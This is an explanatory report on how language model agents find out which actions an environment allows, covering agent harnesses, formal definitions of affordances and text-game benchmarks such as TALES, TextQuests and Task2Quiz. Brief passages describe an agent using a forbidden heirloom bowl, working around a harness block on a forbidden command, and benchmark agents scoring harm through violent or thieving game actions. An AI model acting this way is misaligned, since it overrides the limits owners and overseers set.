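# How language model agents discover which actions an environment allows

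## What does it mean for an agent to know which actions an environment allows?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a language model agent, the model writes commands, and other software tries to carry them out in an environment such as a text game, a simulated house, a robot's workspace or an ordinary computer. Some commands fail because the object is missing, the door is locked, the robot's arm is too short or the software has no such function.

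In affordance discovery, an agent finds out which commands work by trying them and reading the responses. An agent can also rely on its prior, the expectations it has from training before it interacts with the environment. For example, a model trained on descriptions of thousands of kitchens will open a cupboard to look for a bowl without experimenting first. Discovery and reliance on a prior often produce the same behaviour, and much of the research tries to tell them apart.

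### The agent loop and the harness

Agents work in a loop in which they observe, reason, issue an action and receive feedback. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

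The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a task. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, stress that only the text given to the model changes. Anything an agent learns during the task must therefore be in that text, or in notes that the software stores and gives back to the model later.

Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a system as an agent harness if it has a loop of reasoning, action and observation, a tool interface through which the model perceives and changes an environment, active management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. An evaluation harness, by contrast, runs a system on a set of tasks and grades the result.

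Two parts of the agent harness matter most for what an agent can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, calls them the observation interface, which turns raw signals such as terminal output or screenshots into something the model can use, and the action interface, which turns the model's output into operations that a computer can execute. An agent interacts with its environment only through these interfaces. If the action interface has no operation for dragging an icon, the agent cannot drag icons, even if the operating system supports it. If the observation interface cuts off a long error message, the agent may never learn why its command failed. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) make a related point about measurement in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, arguing that a benchmark score describes a model together with its harness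 and that a report of the score should identify both.

### Affordances in psychology and design

The perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance is a relation between the environment and the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other. Similarly, the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Determining what a thing affords therefore requires knowing the animal as well as the thing's physical properties.

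Gibson also held that an affordance does not change as the animal's needs change. A postbox affords letter-posting to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal service, even someone with nothing to post today. An animal can overlook an affordance, perceive one that does not exist, or judge that a real one is absent. Gibson gives the example of a person who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. He also cites an experiment in which researchers extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, although it would have held them. Agents can likewise try actions that will not work or fail to try ones that would.

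Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, where it took on a narrower meaning. In his later essay *Affordances and Design*, he wrote that he should have said "perceived affordance", because designers care more about what a user believes is possible than about what actually is. A computer with a mouse affords clicking on every pixel of its screen. Most of those clicks do nothing, and the designer's problem is whether the user perceives that clicking in a particular place is meaningful. Norman also distinguished affordances from conventions. Dragging a scroll bar down moves the text up only because designers chose that arrangement, and early systems sometimes did the reverse. Much of what a language model expects of software is convention in this sense, so those expectations hold only where the designers followed the convention.

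Psychologists still argue over whether an action counts as an affordance when nothing in the environment reveals it. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a commentary on a psychology blog, argues that it does not. A reader objects in the comments that animals can perceive only some of the affordances around them and that the rest still exist. Research on agents needs the reader's broader view, because an agent can discover only what already exists. In this report, an affordance is an action that a particular agent can successfully carry out in a particular situation, whether or not the agent knows it. Norman's perceived affordance corresponds to what the agent believes it can do.

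### The formal definition

"Successfully" needs a definition of its own. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward, supplies one. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, start from the *intent* of an action: the outcome that the action should bring about. They write both the intended outcome and the actual outcome as probability distributions over the next state of the environment. An action *a* in a state *s* satisfies its intent if

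d(I(s, a), P(s, a)) ≤ ε

where I is the intended distribution, P is the actual one, d measures the distance between them, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The affordances are the state-action pairs that pass this test.

The distance in the paper is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If a sticky door opens on four tries out of five, "open" has a probability of 1 under the intent and 0.8 in the world, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Opening the door is then an affordance with a tolerance of 0.25 but not with a tolerance of 0.1. If a robot tries to move left into a wall right beside it, it stays where it is, so the distance is 1 and the pair would count as an affordance only under a tolerance that admits every pair.

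This definition depends on whether an action would work, regardless of its reward or whether it is a good idea. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which allows an agent to make coffee even if the agent should go to sleep soon.

Real tasks rarely take a single step, so *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to skills that take several, such as driving to a location to collect a passenger. The intent then covers everything that happens from the start of the skill to its end. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to language models and robots. It defines an affordance as a selection of state-action pairs that are likely to achieve the corresponding intents. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot hand is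 right next to the block, because the pick-up routine ends with the block in the gripper, but not when the hand is across the room and the same routine would close on air.

The 2026 paper also covers how far an affordance carries over from one task to another. Grasping a block with nothing on top of it should work whether the job is to build a tower or to clear the table, but placing one block inside another works only if a hollow block of the right size is present. The paper calls an affordance robust if, for a task drawn at random from a given range, the probability that it falls short of its intent stays below a set limit. An agent that acts on its prior in effect assumes that an affordance is robust and that its environment lies within the range. Accurate beliefs about affordances also shorten planning, because the agent can leave other actions out of its search.

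The formal definition omits part of discovery because it takes the intent as given, by a person, a planner or earlier learning. An agent facing an unlabelled lever has no intended outcome to check against, so it has to find out what the lever does before it can test whether the lever does it reliably.

### States, observations and admissible actions

An agent usually cannot see everything that determines whether its action will work. The standard mathematical description of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, a tool for generating text games, use it for games in which a player types commands and reads descriptions. Leaving out rewards, it has four ingredients:

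- the state sₜ, which is everything true of the environment at step t, including what the agent cannot see
- the observation oₜ, which is what the agent receives, such as a description of a room
- the action aₜ, which the agent picks from the action space A, the set of all commands it could issue
- the transition T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each next state after an action.

A description may mention a chest without revealing that it is locked. The lock is part of the environment's state, but the agent doesn't observe it until it tries to open the chest. To choose well, the agent has to use its whole history of observations and actions, because the latest observation alone may be ambiguous.

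The action space is much larger than the set of actions that do anything. Côté and colleagues explain that the interpreter of a typical text game accepts any string of characters but recognises only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and that only some of the recognised commands change the state. They call the commands that change the state admissible. The admissible actions in state s form a subset A(s) of the action space A. *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces* (2018) uses the same definition and notes that human players normally get no list of commands, so learning to phrase a valid one is a large part of the game.

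Read strictly, the definition excludes commands such as "look" and "inventory", which report on the state without changing it. But an agent needs those commands to explore. It is more useful to call an action admissible if the environment accepts it and it can have an effect in the current state, counting new information as an effect.

A(s) can also change as the agent acts. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) designed text games in which both the available actions and their effects can change during play. Outside games, the action space may have no clear boundary. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes environments for language model agents with the same states, actions and transitions, but adds that an action can be free text or a call to an outside tool. It calls the actions that the model can execute "permissible",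 which blurs the difference between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do, a difference that becomes important as soon as the agent works for somebody.

### A kitchen with six commands

In a constructed example, a household robot has to fetch a bowl for soup. A plain bowl is in a closed cupboard. An heirloom bowl stands on the counter, and the owner has told the robot not to use it. The robot considers six commands.

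| Command | Valid | Possible now | Useful for the task | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open cupboard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| open window | yes | yes | no | yes |
| take plain bowl | yes | no, the cupboard is closed | yes, once the cupboard is open | yes |
| take heirloom bowl | yes | yes | yes | no |
| lift refrigerator | yes | no | no | yes |
| zest lemon | no | no | no | yes |

A command is syntactically valid if the software that interprets commands can parse it. "Zest lemon" is invalid because the interpreter has no verb "zest". "Lift refrigerator" parses but fails because this robot is too weak, though a forklift could do it. "Take plain bowl" fails temporarily because of an unmet precondition, something that must already be true for the action to work. The robot can meet it by opening the cupboard.

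In the starting state, A(s) contains "open cupboard", "open window" and "take heirloom bowl". Opening the cupboard adds "take plain bowl" to the set and removes "open cupboard", because the door is already open. Action grounding means choosing actions based on such facts, including the robot's own limits.

Feedback helps an agent make some of these distinctions. An agent told that the verb is unknown can try other words, and one told that the cupboard is closed can open it first. If the environment answers every failure with "nothing happens", the agent has to experiment to find the cause.

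Feedback from the kitchen doesn't show the robot what it is permitted to do. If it picks up the heirloom bowl, the gripper closes, the bowl rises and the environment reports success, just as with the plain bowl. The robot can know that the heirloom bowl is off limits only if someone has said so or the harness contains a rule. Codex CLI states such limits in its opening prompt, which, according to Bolin, describes the file and network restrictions, when the agent should ask the user before running a command, and any folders it may write to.

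A harness can enforce limits as well as give instructions. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox from the permission model. The sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach. The permission model determines which actions within those limits the agent may take automatically, which need a person's approval and which are prohibited. The two can fail independently. For example, an agent can delete files without authority even when its sandbox is intact.

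When the harness blocks a forbidden command, the command fails much as an impossible one does. Unless the error message gives the reason, the agent can't tell from the failure that the command was forbidden, and it may try to work around the block to get the same result.

### Why success does not show learning

Suppose the robot opens the cupboard, takes the plain bowl and finishes in two steps. It may have inferred from the scene that the cupboard was worth opening, or it may equally have followed a routine that suits nearly every kitchen in its training data and that it would have followed here whatever the feedback. When a kitchen matches the agent's prior expectations, an agent that updates its beliefs and one that ignores all feedback can issue identical commands. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to improvement over repeated attempts. On a familiar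 task, a rising score may mean that the agent learned a rule, or only that it recovered knowledge from pretraining.

The difference appears when the prior is wrong, though even then good learning has to be defined with care. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) sets up a text puzzle in which a locked chest blocks an exit and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The game lists the valid actions, so the agent is uncertain only about what they do. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, another tool opens it. If the key fails once, the agent therefore cannot tell whether it was unlucky or the rule is different.

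Suppose an ideal agent starts with a 10 per cent probability that the rule has changed, and that in the changed world the key never works and the hammer always does. After one failure with the key, that probability rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. After two, it reaches 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 74 per cent. The hammer is more likely to work than the key once the probability passes 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44 per cent. So the agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer, as the paper's ideal agent also does. Repeating a failed action once is reasonable in this case, but repeating it ten times would mean that the agent was not updating or had started out extraordinarily confident that the rule had not changed.

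Researchers have five main ways to separate what an agent learns from what it assumes. They can supply the rules, as Battleday and colleagues do by running a model on the same games with and without a short description of the dynamics and winning condition. The description includes no strategy advice, so a gap between the two runs suggests that the difficulty lies in discovering the rules. They can contradict the agent's prior expectations, as Li and colleagues do with a game in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. They can rename objects so that familiar words no longer reveal what the objects do; TextWorld can replace names with tokens such as "container1". They can ask the agent to predict an action's outcome before taking it, and check whether the predictions improve with experience. And they can count ineffective actions, which are commands that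 the environment rejects or that change nothing and reveal nothing.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A model trained on many trick puzzles may expect the obvious answer to be wrong, and would then pass a test built on contradiction without learning anything from it. A fair design also includes worlds that agree with the prior, and *EvoBelief* (2026) compares the same agent in both kinds. Renaming can leave the original meaning obvious, as "container1" does, or it can confuse the agent with strange vocabulary unrelated to the rules. Li and colleagues similarly change the characters, objects or layout between attempts in half of their games but keep the underlying rule, so an agent gains little from memorising a winning sequence of moves.

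Prediction is the most direct test of what an agent knows about its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues propose checking that an agent's prediction error on new cases falls after it receives a set of observations, and falls further than that of an otherwise identical agent that never received them. Without this control, good predictions could come entirely from the agent's prior knowledge. Even with it, the test measures only what the agent knows, because an agent can predict correctly and still choose bad actions.

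Ineffective actions are easy to count, but the counts can be misleading. A failed command can be a sensible experiment, as the second try with the key was. The clearest sign of a problem is an agent that repeats a command in an unchanged state when the environment is deterministic and has already shown it the result. A low count is weak evidence that the agent knows which actions are allowed if the harness listed the admissible actions at every step.

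## What have text adventure games shown?

A text adventure has fixed rules, and players normally have to discover what those rules allow. Each run also leaves a complete record of the agent's commands and the game's replies, so researchers can trace where the agent went wrong. Jordan (2025) points out that several studies instead give a model a full description of the world and ask for an entire plan, which is easier to grade but leaves out exploration.

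### Parser games and their action space

In a parser game, the player types a short command such as "open mailbox". The parser, the part of the program that interprets commands, looks up the words in the game's vocabulary, identifies the verb and any objects, and checks whether those objects are within reach. If these steps succeed, the game carries out the action and prints a description of the result. Otherwise, most games print an error message that shows whether the parser could not interpret the command or interpreted it but could not carry it out. Some parsers accept several phrases for the same action, so "take lamp", "get lamp" and "pick up lamp" have the same effect.

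Zork I, a treasure hunt game published by Infocom in 1980, recognises 697 words, and some of its commands are five words long, such as "put painting in trophy case". In *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (2020), Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht count 697⁵, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, possible five-word strings. An agent typing one every second would need roughly five million years to try them all. Nearly all of the strings are gibberish, and most of the grammatical ones refer to objects that are elsewhere or to actions the objects don't allow.

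This number is less of an obstacle for a language model than for an agent with no prior knowledge, because the model's prior already makes "open mailbox" far more likely than a random string of words. But the model can't infer from its prior alone what the designers of a particular game chose, such as whether there is a trapdoor under the rug or which of two sensible phrasings the parser accepts.

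Most benchmarks shrink the problem by giving the agent some help. One common aid is a set of templates, which are command patterns with blanks, such as "put ___ in ___". Zork I has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, so Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht count 237 × 697², or about 115 million, ways to fill them in. That is over a million times fewer than the five-word strings. An agent with templates doesn't have to discover which verbs exist or what grammar they take, but it still has to discover which objects they work on. Help text that lists the available command patterns gives the agent much the same information.

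A list of admissible commands leaves the agent far less to discover, because it can no longer make an invalid choice. The list can also reveal preconditions, since "unlock chest" will appear only once the agent is carrying the key. The agent then only has to learn what the commands do and which are worth issuing. Jericho, a collection of human-written games that Hausknecht and colleagues released for research in 2020, can produce such a list by trying candidate commands and recording which ones change the game's state, so the software runs the experiments that the agent would otherwise have to run. Methods that prune an agent's commands start from the same idea.

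In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021), Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht tested how much an agent can achieve with such a list and no understanding at all. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on Jericho games but replaced the text of observations and commands with hashes, codes that stay the same whenever the same text recurs but carry none of its meaning. The agent still scored well because it had learned over many attempts that choosing one code in the presence of another tended to lead to points. A good score under these conditions is therefore not evidence that an agent understands what it reads.

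The hashed agent also learned almost purely by discovery, since it could have no expectations about mailboxes or lamps, although the list had already excluded everything that would fail. Language model agents, by contrast, start with strong expectations, and benchmarks usually give them a single attempt of a few hundred commands.

### What the main suites contain

TextWorld (Côté and colleagues) generates games from a fixed set of rules. Its games most often used with language models are cooking tasks, in which the agent must find a recipe's ingredients and prepare them as instructed. ALFWorld (Shridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated house in text and sets chores that involve finding, preparing and moving objects, with a reward only when the chore is complete. ScienceWorld (Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets tasks from elementary school science, many of which have several solutions.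 For example, an agent can heat a substance with either the oven in the kitchen or the blast furnace in the workshop. Some actions make the task impossible to finish, so the agent has to restart.

These three suites are synthetic, so the games in each follow common rules, and what an agent learns about doors or ovens in one game should hold in the next. Jericho's games lack this consistency. People wrote them for entertainment, and they range from an office worker's morning to Lovecraftian horror. An agent can finish some in 17 commands, while others take more than 500.

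### TALES: playing with almost no instructions

In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models on 122 games from these suites and from TextWorldExpress, a faster version of TextWorld with a stricter parser. They told each model in the prompt that it was playing a text game, that it should aim for the highest score and reply with a single short phrase, and that it could type "help" when stuck. They did not list the admissible commands or explain the rules. Each model played each game five times, with a limit of 100 commands per run.

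The table gives the best average score in each suite, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Suite | Games | Average length of a solution | Best standard model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 commands | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 commands | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 commands | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 commands | 82.3 | 80.1 |
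| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 commands | 9.5 | 13.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in every suite among models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The best reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 or a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the suite. The Gemini preview scored 13.4 per cent on Jericho, in a single run.

Solution length does not account for all of these differences. ALFWorld chores need fewer than six commands on average, yet the best standard model failed a quarter of them. Scoring is part of the reason, because ALFWorld gives no partial credit and ScienceWorld does. Based on the transcripts, feedback may be another reason.

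ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" whenever a command fails, whether the parser could not interpret it or the action was impossible. An agent can hold only one object at a time, but the game never displays this rule. Cui and colleagues found that even the best agents failed to infer it. Typically, an agent picked up something loosely related to its task, then tried to take the object it needed without realising that it had to put the first one down.

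An agent can discover a carrying limit by experiment. Suppose that an agent holding a mug tries to take a knife from the counter and reads "Nothing happens". It may have used the wrong words, it may be in the wrong place, the knife may be missing, or its hand may be full. But the same phrasing worked for the mug, and the last description listed a knife on this counter. The agent can test whether its full hand is the problem by putting the mug down and repeating the command. Its prior knowledge makes it less likely to try this, because a person in a real kitchen can easily carry a mug and a knife at once.

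Agents coped better with another ALFWorld rule, that they must go to a cupboard or table before they can use it. Some missed the rule at first and did not infer it from their failed actions, but most followed it once they had typed "help" and read the list of commands.

ScienceWorld prints informative error messages, and agents' most common failure of inference there was not using them. In one example, an agent incorrectly phrased a command to pick up an object, read the error and left the room without trying another phrasing. Weaker models fell into loops of repeated commands, and some repeatedly restarted the game. Cui and colleagues link this decline to ScienceWorld's size. The environment has 26 command templates, compared with ALFWorld's 13, many more irrelevant objects, and rooms that connect to only a few others.

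In Zork I, agents repeatedly tried commands that had already failed or walked in circles among the same few locations. Some tried to use objects they had seen earlier in a different place. Some did not realise that they needed a light source to survive in the dark, where a monster called a grue kills the player. Others spent many turns trying to open a door that would not open, even though they had found another way round. Several of the stronger agents also made these mistakes. The first 100 commands of a walkthrough would earn about 29 per cent of the game's points, and the best agents earned less than half of that.

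Cui and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are hard to classify. An agent that acts as though it holds an object it failed to pick up may have misread the error message, or may have read it correctly and not learned from it. The harness also contributed to the failures. The researchers discarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning after every step, keeping only its commands and the game's replies in the prompt, and its later reasoning sometimes contradicted its earlier reasoning. An agent that worked out why a door was stuck would have had to work it out again on the next turn.

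### TextQuests: the same games with and without hints

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models longer runs, allowing 500 commands in each of 25 Infocom games, including all three Zork games. At each turn the model received the entire history of observations, reasoning and commands, wrote a brief justification and issued one command. It had no tools or notes. It could use a "restore" command to return to any earlier point in the game, so it could try something risky and then undo it. The researchers found that this option improved results by more than 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

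The points in Infocom's games are a poor measure of a player's progress because they often reward side trips. Phan and colleagues therefore marked the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish each game, and measured progress as the percentage of these checkpoints the agent reached.

Every model played once without hints and once with the full text of InvisiClues, the official hint booklets, in its prompt. GPT-5 reached 37.8 per cent of the checkpoints without hints and 70.0 per cent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 33.9 to 68.0 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 23.2 to 60.6. No model finished a game without hints, but GPT-5 finished five of the 25 games with them.

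GPT-5's gap of 32 percentage points does not measure only the difficulty of discovering affordances, because the booklets contain much more than affordances. The Zork I booklet has a question about how to operate the control panel at a dam. The answers explain that the player can turn a bolt, needs the wrench to do so, and must activate the panel first. They provide an affordance and two preconditions, but they are also most of the solution. An agent without the booklet must find out what the bolt does and also decide that the bolt is worth its attention. In *Wishbringer*, another Infocom game, one hint states that the player cannot unlock a certain gate and should leave through a different one, which saves the agent from a long and pointless search.

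The gap also depends on how well a model can use a booklet. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model tested, improved only from 4.8 to 7.7 per cent with the same text. GPT-5 still missed 30 per cent of the checkpoints even with every hint, so missing information cannot have been its only problem. To isolate the effect of knowing the affordances, researchers would need a third condition in which the agent learns what each object can do but not which puzzles matter, similar to the short rule descriptions that Battleday and colleagues give in DiG-bench.

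TextQuests also measures harm. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues labelled harmful actions in these games by degree of harm, even where other considerations might justify the actions. An agent's harm score for a game is the sum of these degrees over all its actions, and the benchmark averages the scores over 25 games. GPT-5 scored 17.2 without hints and 21.8 with them, while Grok 4 scored 30.4 and 31.4. With hints, harm rose for 15 of the 22 models tested and fell for seven.

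The harm score is a running total, so an agent that plays for longer accumulates more harm, and Phan and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of steps when runs differ in length. Without hints, GPT-5's total was 17.2 in runs of 500 commands and 26.2 in runs of 800, but its rate stayed at a little over 3 points per 100 commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from about 3 to about 5. An agent that gets further in a game may also meet more situations that call for violence or theft, and some puzzles have no peaceful solution. The measure is still useful because, as with the heirloom bowl in the kitchen example, the games' replies do not show an agent which actions it should avoid.

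### Task2Quiz: asking agents what they learned

Scores and checkpoints measure what an agent achieved. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also questioned agents about the environment after they had played. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 TextWorld environments with between three and 20 rooms. They locked 40 per cent of the doors or containers, added useless keys and other distractions, and chose 224 short tasks that together would take an agent through as much of each environment as possible. They then asked 1,967 questions about where objects were, how rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were open, closed or locked.

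The correct answer depends on what the agent did. If it never tried to open a locked box, the grading program marks "Is the box locked?" as unanswerable for that run.

The table gives results, in per cent, for agents that kept their full history in the prompt.

| Model | Tasks completed | Locations | Keys and locks | Open, closed or locked | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
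| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 49.4 | 27.6 | 54.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 63.4 | 44.3 | 43.7 | 58.6 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks and had the lowest overall quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed by far the fewest and had the highest. Evidently, an agent that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily know the environment better. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy environments and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score changed much less.

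All four models did worst, or nearly so, on whether things were open, closed or locked, the questions that come closest to asking about affordances. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little because developers optimise them to finish a task in few steps. That is plausible, but some of the errors may come from guessing. If an agent never tried a box, the correct response is that the question has no answer for that run, and the agent loses points only if it answers anyway. Such an answer would rest entirely on the agent's prior expectations about boxes. The same scoring rule may inflate Qwen3-32B's results, since an agent that gets less done is asked more questions whose correct answer is that it cannot know. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how large both effects are.

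### Memorised walkthroughs, step limits and long histories

The 2025 results have at least three explanations that compete with a failure to discover affordances.

Walkthroughs for Zork I and other Infocom games have been available for decades, and language models have probably trained on them. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect this because Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly mentioned Zork by name in its reasoning. Since memorisation can inflate scores, success in a famous game is weak evidence that a model discovered which actions the game allows. Memorisation cannot easily explain failure, though, and the models' poor results in Zork I are more striking if they had seen walkthroughs.

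A second TALES result helps explain how both can be true. In a game called Simon Says With Memory, the agent receives a list of commands at the start and must issue them in order. Nine of the 34 models did well on the hardest version. Those models could follow a walkthrough in the prompt, but they could not reconstruct one from training and keep it matched to the game's current state. Partial recall may even hurt performance if a model remembers that a door opens but forgets what opened it, although neither study tested this.

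High scores on synthetic games call for caution for a different reason. TextWorld can generate layouts that no model has seen, so memorised command sequences are of little use. But cooking in TextWorld works much as ordinary text describes it, so even scores of 95 per cent and above may reflect what a model already knew more than what it learned in the game.

Step limits account for some of the gap, probably a small part. In TALES, a perfect player could collect 57 per cent of the points in the Jericho games within 100 commands, while the best agent collected 13.4 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the perfect player follows a walkthrough, whose author has already explored the game. TextQuests provides better evidence. When Phan and colleagues extended runs from 500 to 800 commands, GPT-5's progress without hints rose from 37.8 to 41.2 per cent, a relative gain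 of about 9 per cent for 60 per cent more commands. GPT-5 mini had a larger relative gain, from 15.9 to 21.1 per cent. Human players can spend over 30 hours on one of these games, so runs much longer than 800 commands might still show a larger effect.

Some evaluations limit spending instead of steps. Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* gives each model a nominal 15 cents to get as far as it can in nine text adventures. Such a limit favours cheap models, which can afford more experiments.

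Long histories are the strongest of the competing explanations. The record of a TextQuests game can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the models made more mistakes about their own past as the record grew. They were wrong about having picked up items and, in *Zork I*, about the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse directions that were still in the prompt. All the leading models also struggled in *Zork I*'s maze, according to Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the benchmark. In such cases the agent had the information it needed and did not use it. An agent that repeats a failed command after 300 turns may also have lost track of the failure, even if it interpreted the failure correctly at the time.

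But long histories do not explain every failure. Agents failed because of the one-object limit in ALFWorld, where a complete solution takes about six commands and a whole run at most 100. In Task2Quiz, GLM-4.6's knowledge held fairly steady from the easy to the hard environments, even though the hard ones involve five times as many tasks and so a much longer record. Liu and colleagues also tried three memory systems that store selected information in place of the full history. With one, Mem0, GLM-4.6's task success fell from 61 to 39 per cent. The researchers suggest that such systems discard the small details that an environment's rules depend on.

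### Results from 2026

The models tested in TALES and TextQuests are now well over a year old, so their scores do not represent current models. Later results come from different games and harnesses and cannot be compared directly with the 2025 tables, but some are relevant to the same questions.

NetHack is a dungeon game with thousands of interacting rules, and the game ends when the character dies. It is included in BALROG, a benchmark that Paglieri and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, BALROG gives the agent a description of the valid actions, such as "eat: eat something", and scores its progress from 0 to 100. The agent therefore doesn't have to discover which commands exist, but it still has to learn when a command works, for example which corpses are safe to eat.

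*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny was still building harnesses by hand and watching models struggle. This time the agent wrote its own harness. It used code for tedious actions and kept its memory in files, which avoids the single, very long history that caused so much trouble in TextQuests.

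The victory in Kenny's NetHack run shows that a language model agent can get through a long and unforgiving game. It reveals less about how agents discover which actions a game allows, because the agent could consult outside information, even NetHack's source code, and read the rules that a new player has to learn by dying. The run also doesn't count as a BALROG score, because the harness and the information available were different.

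A much smaller game gives better evidence on memorisation. In April 2026 a blogger created a ten-room adventure in which the player must find a handle, fit it to a crank and use the crank to turn a central room until its openings line up with the neighbouring doorways. In June, derekjames still reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models did badly. Later that year, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reported the first solution, by Claude Opus 5 running in the author's own harness. One person's test of one game is thin evidence, but the game is so new that the model's training data probably doesn't include a walkthrough.

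Models have also made progress on other puzzles without memorised answers. Quesma (2026) retested models in August on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. BALROG also includes a version of the game. Quesma looked for signs that the models already knew the solutions and found none, and it calls the improvement of recent Grok, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek models stunning.

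The 2025 findings on whether models improve during play have held up longer than those on how well new models play. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The models barely improved, even though they had the rules from the start. Because they didn't have to discover which moves were legal, the result is more about learning strategy from experience than about learning affordances. But it suggests that old models and an awkward parser were not the only reasons the agents Cui and colleagues studied in Zork I kept repeating actions that had already failed.

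## Can agents learn rules that are hidden or contradict their expectations?

The models that played Earthborne Rangers had the rules from the start. In three benchmarks from 2026, agents must work out the rules in environments built so that no walkthrough would exist. The best agents score close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the best model won 50 of the 70 games in DiG-bench, and three models together succeeded in only 6 of 150 attempts at a set of mazes. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the agents could see and remember.

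### ARC-AGI-3: no instructions and no stated goal

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation presents 135 small, turn-based video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on any of the 4,096 cells. It knows which of these controls are available but not what they do. From the prompt, it learns only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply, so it also has to discover the goal.

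The designers wanted to measure learning rather than prior knowledge, so they restricted the games to what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist, move and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted some lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

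The games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier, and their mechanisms overlap little with those in the other two sets, so a score on the public games is weaker evidence of how an agent handles something new.

### Scoring against first-time players

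The score for each level that an agent completes is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. A level that the agent does not complete scores 0, and a cap slightly above 1 limits the reward for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5.

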